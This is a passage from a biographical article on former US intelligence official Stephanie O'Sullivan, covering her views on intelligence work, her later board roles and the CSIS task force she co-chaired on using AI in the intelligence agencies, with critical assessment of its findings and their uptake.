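Gabbard's case is stronger on analysis than on sharing. The council can monitor a threat without warning every department that needs to know, and O'Sullivan had stressed the need to get those warnings out. But if other bodies already do this too, a separate centre adds another office to consult. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing which warnings reached their users only because of the centre.

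### Her view of intelligence work

O'Sullivan gave her fullest public account of how she thought about the job in interviews from 2016. She compared her role to an orchestra conductor's in The Cipher Brief's *IC Says Goodbye to one of its Highest Ranking Women*. She woke at about four in the morning, read the news and then was briefed on the night's secret reports. Her favourite part of the day was the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that the agencies prepare for the president. The rest of her day could include both profound and trivial matters. She told Trajectory that staff surveys showed people loved working at ODNI, and that closer study traced this to the parking.

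O'Sullivan named the analysis of very large data sets as one of the intelligence community's greatest challenges, and called it both an opportunity and a threat. The same methods that help the agencies find a terrorist can help a foreign government find an American spy. An officer abroad may work under cover, with a false job or identity. If the officer's travel, phone use and spending don't fit that cover, a foreign government may be able to detect the mismatch by using a computer to compare millions of such records. O'Sullivan said only that the agencies had to worry about cover, and did not describe any case where it had failed.

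O'Sullivan estimated that about 80 per cent of her worry at night was over something she might have missed, and 20 per cent over something she might have got wrong. "I know what I think," she said, so she valued colleagues who thought differently and might spot what she had overlooked. She also told young women entering intelligence that being different was a strength, because the agencies could not risk groupthink.

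Her fear of missing something dated from 11 September 2001, when she was at the CIA. She told The Cipher Brief that the day after the attacks, she felt the agencies had failed. Her best day as PDDNI came about two months into the job, when a raid killed Osama bin Laden. Her experience of 9/11 was also behind her defence of ODNI, which some politicians wanted to shrink or abolish. She argued that every agency wanted to find the crucial piece of information, and that ODNI's task was to see how the pieces fitted together.

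Dissent is a sensible protection against missed clues, but it has to reach the person who decides. A deputy who invites disagreement hears only from the people in the meeting, which leaves out most junior analysts in the 16 agencies. O'Sullivan did not explain how she dealt with this problem.

O'Sullivan was firm that intelligence officers should stay out of policy. By 2016 she was briefing the president herself, and she would give the facts and her best judgment, then leave before the discussion of what to do. She said an officer who joined in would start "cheering from one side". She had applied a similar rule in 2011, when Chambliss asked whether the DNI should have a policy role in decisions to transfer prisoners from Guantánamo Bay. She said it was appropriate to consult the DNI, since the agencies could assess the risks.

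She acknowledged that because her rule was to leave the room, she did not hear how her information affected a decision. She learned whether she had been right by reading reports for weeks afterwards. She was enjoying David Priess's new history of the President's Daily Brief, partly because former presidents explained in it how they had used what they were told.

### Departure and the question of an acting directorship

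O'Sullivan announced months before the November 2016 election that she would leave after it, so her departure was not a response to Donald Trump's victory. She told The Cipher Brief that she would not miss testifying to Congress. She respected its oversight but disliked being drawn into the politicisation of intelligence.

Some online biographies list her as acting DNI on 20 January 2017, the day Trump took office, but this is unconfirmed. The Congressional Research Service records that Clapper and O'Sullivan both left in January and names only Michael Dempsey as acting DNI from that month. An archived copy of ODNI's *Leadership* page from around the handover also lists Dempsey as acting DNI and gives no names for the posts of DNI and PDDNI.

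O'Sullivan could legally have exercised Clapper's powers for a very short period if he left even a few hours before she did. If they left together, the next in line was Dempsey, the Deputy DNI for Intelligence Integration, under the order of succession in Obama's (2013) *Memorandum on Designation of Officers*. The exact time of O'Sullivan's resignation would settle the matter, but the Congressional Research Service gives only the month.

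## Boards, the Biden transition and the task force on AI, from 2017

After leaving government in January 2017, O'Sullivan joined the boards of several organisations that work for the US government. She also co-chaired a year-long study of how the intelligence agencies should use artificial intelligence (AI).

The table of O'Sullivan's later posts combines biographies from the websites of HII, Centrus Energy, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Virginia Tech. These biographies omit many of the dates.

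| Organisation | What it does | O'Sullivan's role |
|---|---|---|
| The Aerospace Corporation | Runs a federally funded research centre for space programmes | Trustee from 7 June 2017, acting chair from 1 May 2021, chair from 11 June 2021; has since left |
| HII | Builds warships | Director |
| Centrus Energy | Supplies nuclear fuel | Director |
| In-Q-Tel | Invests in technology firms for the intelligence agencies | Trustee |
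| HRL Laboratories | Private research, formerly as Hughes Research Laboratories | Director |
| Battelle Memorial Institute | Non-profit research | Director, according to an undated CSET biography |
| CSET | Studies technology and security policy | Former Distinguished Fellow |
| Virginia Tech | University with a national security institute | Advisory board member |

HII's biography does not mention Centrus, although Centrus lists her as a director, so its omission of Battelle does not show whether she is still at Battelle. The biography lists her election to the National Academy of Engineering in 2019.

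She was vice chair of Aerospace's board before it elected her chair, according to Satellite Markets' *Aerospace Corporation Elect New Board Leaders* (2021). Her vice chair, the retired Air Force general Paul Selva, succeeded her when her term on the board ended, as ExecutiveBiz's *Paul Selva, David Thompson Named to Leadership Roles on Aerospace Corp. Board* reported. He was chair by the time of the company's 2025 annual report, which opens with Pemberton and Selva's *A Letter from the Chair of the Board, and the President*. Trustees can serve up to three consecutive three-year terms, according to The Aerospace Corporation's *Board of Trustees*, so her departure was probably routine.

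HII builds nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines for the US Navy. It also sells surveillance, cyber and AI services to the military, which is closer to O'Sullivan's old field. Centrus sells enriched uranium mainly to power companies, but has also produced a more highly enriched fuel for the Department of Energy.

Her ties to these companies raise an ordinary question about conflicts of interest, because she has also kept working for the agencies. CSET described her as an independent contractor for the CIA, and HII notes that she supports studies for the Department of Defense, ODNI and the CIA. An adviser who sits on a supplier's board could favour that supplier, even unintentionally. Aerospace states that it holds its trustees to strict conflict-of-interest standards. The subjects of her studies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any involved a company she helped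 to oversee. No published criticism of these ties is known, nor any reply from her.

In November 2020, O'Sullivan joined President-elect Biden's transition. The Biden-Harris Transition (2020) set up agency review teams to evaluate how federal agencies were operating, so that the new administration would be ready on its first day. LittleSis' *Biden Agency Review Teams* lists her among the members. Talking Points Memo's *Biden-Harris Transition Names Agency Review Teams* reproduced the official list, which gave members' most recent employers and identified volunteers.

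### How the task force worked

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, created its Technology and Intelligence Task Force to find practical uses for AI, cloud computing, advanced sensors and data analysis in intelligence. O'Sullivan chaired it with Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA and deputy national security adviser. According to CSIS, Haines left at the end of July 2020 and O'Sullivan then chaired it alone. By the time the final report came out in January 2021, Biden had chosen Haines as DNI, as the Intelligence Studies Project's *ISP Participates in Task Force on Technology and Intelligence* (2021) noted. That post would allow her to carry out the report's recommendations.

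The 12 commissioners included Robert Cardillo, O'Sullivan's former counterpart at ODNI, and John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy head during the Peru inquiry. Jason Matheny had run IARPA, the intelligence community's research organisation. Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar, was one of the few who had not held a senior government post.

The work had three phases of three months each, on collecting intelligence, analysing it and delivering it to policymakers. In each phase, the CSIS staff reviewed published work and interviewed officials, companies and researchers, then presented their first findings to a formal meeting of commissioners and outside experts. In 2020, Brian Katz, the research director, wrote a framing paper and separate papers on collection and analysis. CSIS published the final report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, in 2021.

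This was a good way to learn what experienced people thought was wrong, but it was less useful for finding out whether the technology worked, because the staff ran no trials comparing analysts who used AI tools with those who did not. More than a dozen technology firms, including Google, Microsoft and Palantir, briefed the task force, and they had an obvious reason to be optimistic.

Four companies paid for the study: Booz Allen Hamilton, Rebellion Defense, Redhorse and Thomson Reuters Special Services. All four sell technology, data or consulting to government, and the task force urged the agencies to buy commercial AI faster. Booz Allen's *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* promotes the result as "practical advice" and acknowledges the sponsorship. CSIS also disclosed the funding, and there is no evidence that a sponsor changed the text. The National Commission had made a similar complaint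 about slow adoption in 2013, before the companies sponsored the study.

### The three findings

The task force's first finding was that the agencies could already use AI in every part of their work. Software could help schedule satellites, process images, translate intercepted conversations and sort reports for analysts. The commissioners described the agencies as "flatly behind the technology curve" but did not think they needed to wait for better technology.

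The task force blamed culture for the delay. Agency leaders often stay only two or three years, so they bear the cost of a new system but may leave before it produces anything. Analysts trust secret reports more than public information, and case officers are attached to traditional ways of recruiting agents. Data scientists often work apart from the people who collect and analyse intelligence. The task force also thought officials considered the risk of buying a new tool but not of going without it.

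This has some merit, but in its chapter on analysis the CSIS task force counted the limits of AI itself among the primary obstacles, alongside institutional habits. Models could be biased, fail oddly when conditions changed slightly, or reach conclusions that nobody could explain. An analyst who refused to rely on such a model in 2020 may have been careful rather than resistant to change. Some of the other delays were bureaucratic. One software firm told the task force that it had waited 10 months between winning a contract and starting work on it, and another said that two and a half years passed between the agency stating its requirements and the first delivery. These figures come from two individual suppliers and are not averages.

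The third finding was that agencies would lose ground to rivals, particularly China and Russia, and become irrelevant to policymakers if they failed to adapt. The commissioners thought China had an advantage because its government could direct civilian technology firms towards military and intelligence work. They also expected private companies with commercial satellite images and AI to produce assessments as good as the government's, at lower cost and sometimes sooner.

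A rival with better surveillance can expose American spies regardless of what policymakers read. Companies with good public data can describe a protest or a troop movement before the CIA does, but they will rarely know what a foreign leader has privately decided. The task force accepted this limit and wanted to reserve secret methods for hostile plans and intentions that other sources could not reveal.

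### From incoming reports to a finished assessment

The proposals for analysis are the easiest to follow in detail. CSIS's *The Analytic Edge*, the October 2020 paper, describes tools for each stage of an analyst's work. Suppose an analyst covers a foreign army that has begun moving troops towards a border. The tools would fit together roughly like this:

1. Software transcribes and translates intercepted speech and labels vehicles in satellite images. It then ranks the incoming reports by the analyst's subject and past searches, and flags anything urgent.
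2. A language model groups reports about the same event, summarises them and tags them with times, places and people.
3. Another program compares the movements with the army's normal activity. It maps the links between units and commanders, and alerts the analyst to small changes that a person might miss.
4. The language model drafts a routine update, largely from public sources.
5. The analyst forms a judgement, for example that this is an exercise. The software looks for reports that contradict it and suggests other explanations.
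6. The analyst decides what to tell policymakers and how confident to be. Software helps deliver the assessment to the officials who need it.

The task force thought AI was most useful for working out what was happening, while people were better at explaining why. It insisted that AI should not replace analysts, who would spend the time saved in the early stages on judgement.

Data was the main practical difficulty. Models of the time needed large numbers of labelled examples, and only staff with security clearances could label secret ones. The best system would combine secret and public information, but the agencies keep these on separate networks, a barrier that better models do not remove. Commercial models have since become good at translating, summarising and drafting, which supports the task force's view that these uses would soon be practical.

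Ranking reports carries a subtler risk. The October paper described software that would work like an online shop's recommendations, suggesting a report because the analyst had liked a similar one. That could bury the one report showing that the exercise was really an invasion. The task force also wanted software to search for contrary evidence, which would help, but it gave no rule for balancing that search against the recommendations. Its final report did warn of the same danger for policymakers, who might receive only intelligence that supported their preferred policy.

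### Testing and ethics

An AI system can change after the agency accepts it. Its performance may drift as the data changes, or an enemy may slip false data into its training. In the final report, CSIS therefore recommended continuous monitoring and an independent national centre, set up by ODNI and the Department of Defense, to test AI systems by attacking them as an adversary would. It also wanted data scientists and analysts to stay involved in important uses until they had verified that they could trust the model.

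One of the task force's more rigorous proposals was to hold forecasting tournaments in which people, AI models and combinations of the two would predict real events. One team would use only public information. The results would show whether AI improved forecasts and how much secret information added. The agencies already ran an internal prediction market, which pooled many officers' forecasts. The task force said it had been more accurate than traditional analysis in direct comparisons.

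On ethics, the task force endorsed the AI principles that ODNI had already published. It warned that agencies rushing to adopt AI might not ask why they needed it. It recommended common standards for explaining how AI had contributed to an assessment, and a working group on bias. It also recommended that agencies borrow the "model card", a short document stating what a model is for and where it performs badly.

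The privacy proposals were less developed. Searches of public data can collect information about Americans, whom the law protects from much intelligence collection. The task force proposed that ODNI's civil liberties office look for ways to give agencies access to such data and identify rules that needed updating, while respecting individual rights. None of the 12 commissioners came from a civil liberties organisation, and the recommendation starts from the agencies' need for the data. The ethics chapter relies mostly on best practices and does not specify who could stop an agency from using a harmful system.

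### The recommendations and O'Sullivan's former post

The task force made 103 numbered recommendations and singled out several for the incoming DNI:

| Area | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Leadership | An Intelligence Innovation Initiative, with the PDDNI in charge |
| Industry | A board where agencies, companies, researchers and investors would meet quarterly |
| Foreign technology | Twice as many posts for collecting intelligence on it by 2023 |
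| Research | A multi-year fund for fields such as biotechnology and quantum computing |
| Public information | A study of how to organise its use, possibly through a new agency |
| Staff | A new strategy for recruiting and keeping technical talent |
| Allies | A shared cloud with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand |

The commissioners disagreed most visibly about public information. A centre inside one CIA directorate handled it, and none of them thought it belonged there. They considered an independent agency, the State Department and ODNI as alternatives, but could not agree on one, so they asked for a study.

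The proposal closest to O'Sullivan's experience was to make innovation the PDDNI's top priority. The PDDNI would review how the agencies buy technology, press them to share data, and write guidance on weighing the risk of a failed purchase against the risk of doing nothing. The PDDNI would also join a new committee with the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended the same committee.

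The choice makes sense because the PDDNI already had a say in the agencies' largest purchases. A chief technology officer might understand the systems better but would have less influence over budgets. But the PDDNI has many other duties, so a "top priority" would compete with daily crises. The post can also be empty for months, as it was before O'Sullivan's own appointment, which would leave the programme without a leader.

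### What became of the proposals

No one appears to have published a count of which recommendations the government adopted. The available evidence shows that similar ideas are in use, but not that the task force is the reason. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Zegart credited the Biden administration with having many people working on the intelligence agencies' technology problem. Jennifer Ewbank, the CIA's former head of digital innovation, told SpyCast (2024) that some of the agency's biggest risks had been "the risk of inaction". The task force made the same argument, but Ewbank could easily have reached it on her own.

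The question of public information remained unresolved for at least most of 2021. That December, Cardillo joined a panel for CSIS's *Sparking a Revolution in Open Source Intelligence* (2021), before another report on the subject.

The agencies now have senior officials for AI and emerging technology. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, has discussed applying AI to intelligence on the agency's podcast, *The Langley Files*. ODNI lists an Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies and still has a PDDNI, but its list of offices does not show who is responsible for innovation. The politics have also changed. Many of the task force's proposals would have given ODNI new programmes to run, but by 2025 it was cutting back.

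In October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, who had become DNI earlier that year, as White House "AI czar" as well, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton leads the "Super Intelligence Force", which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others. He has called AI a national security issue and rejected calls to pause its development. Gold (*The national intelligence chief steering AI*, 2026) reported that the group was focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

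The task force wanted the DNI's deputy to get AI into the agencies' own work, whereas Clayton's group deals with the industry and the public. The appointment could help the agencies if it gives them closer contact with the companies that build the best models, but it could also leave the DNI less time to oversee how the agencies use those models. There is no public information on how much the agencies now rely on AI in secret work or how often it misleads them.

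### O'Sullivan's own statements on AI

O'Sullivan is not known to have set out her views on AI in her own name in any talk, podcast or article. The 2016 interviews cover very large data sets but not AI as such. CSIS listed ten of the 12 commissioners as speakers when it presented the final report on 14 January 2021, but O'Sullivan was not among them.

The final report is weak evidence of O'Sullivan's personal views because it gives a group's conclusions and CSIS staff did the research. CSIS attributes the report's views solely to "the author(s)" and does not identify who wrote which passage. As co-chair, O'Sullivan presumably accepted the report's general direction, but she may have disagreed with individual recommendations, as the commissioners did over public information.

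The task force wanted the agencies to adopt commercial technology quickly and to do their own research where their needs were unusual. O'Sullivan had told senators much the same in 2011. The task force also wanted the agencies to release unfinished software to users early, whereas she had stressed mature technology for major systems. The two positions are compatible, since engineers can correct software after release but can rarely repair a satellite in orbit. Whether O'Sullivan would draw that distinction is unknown.
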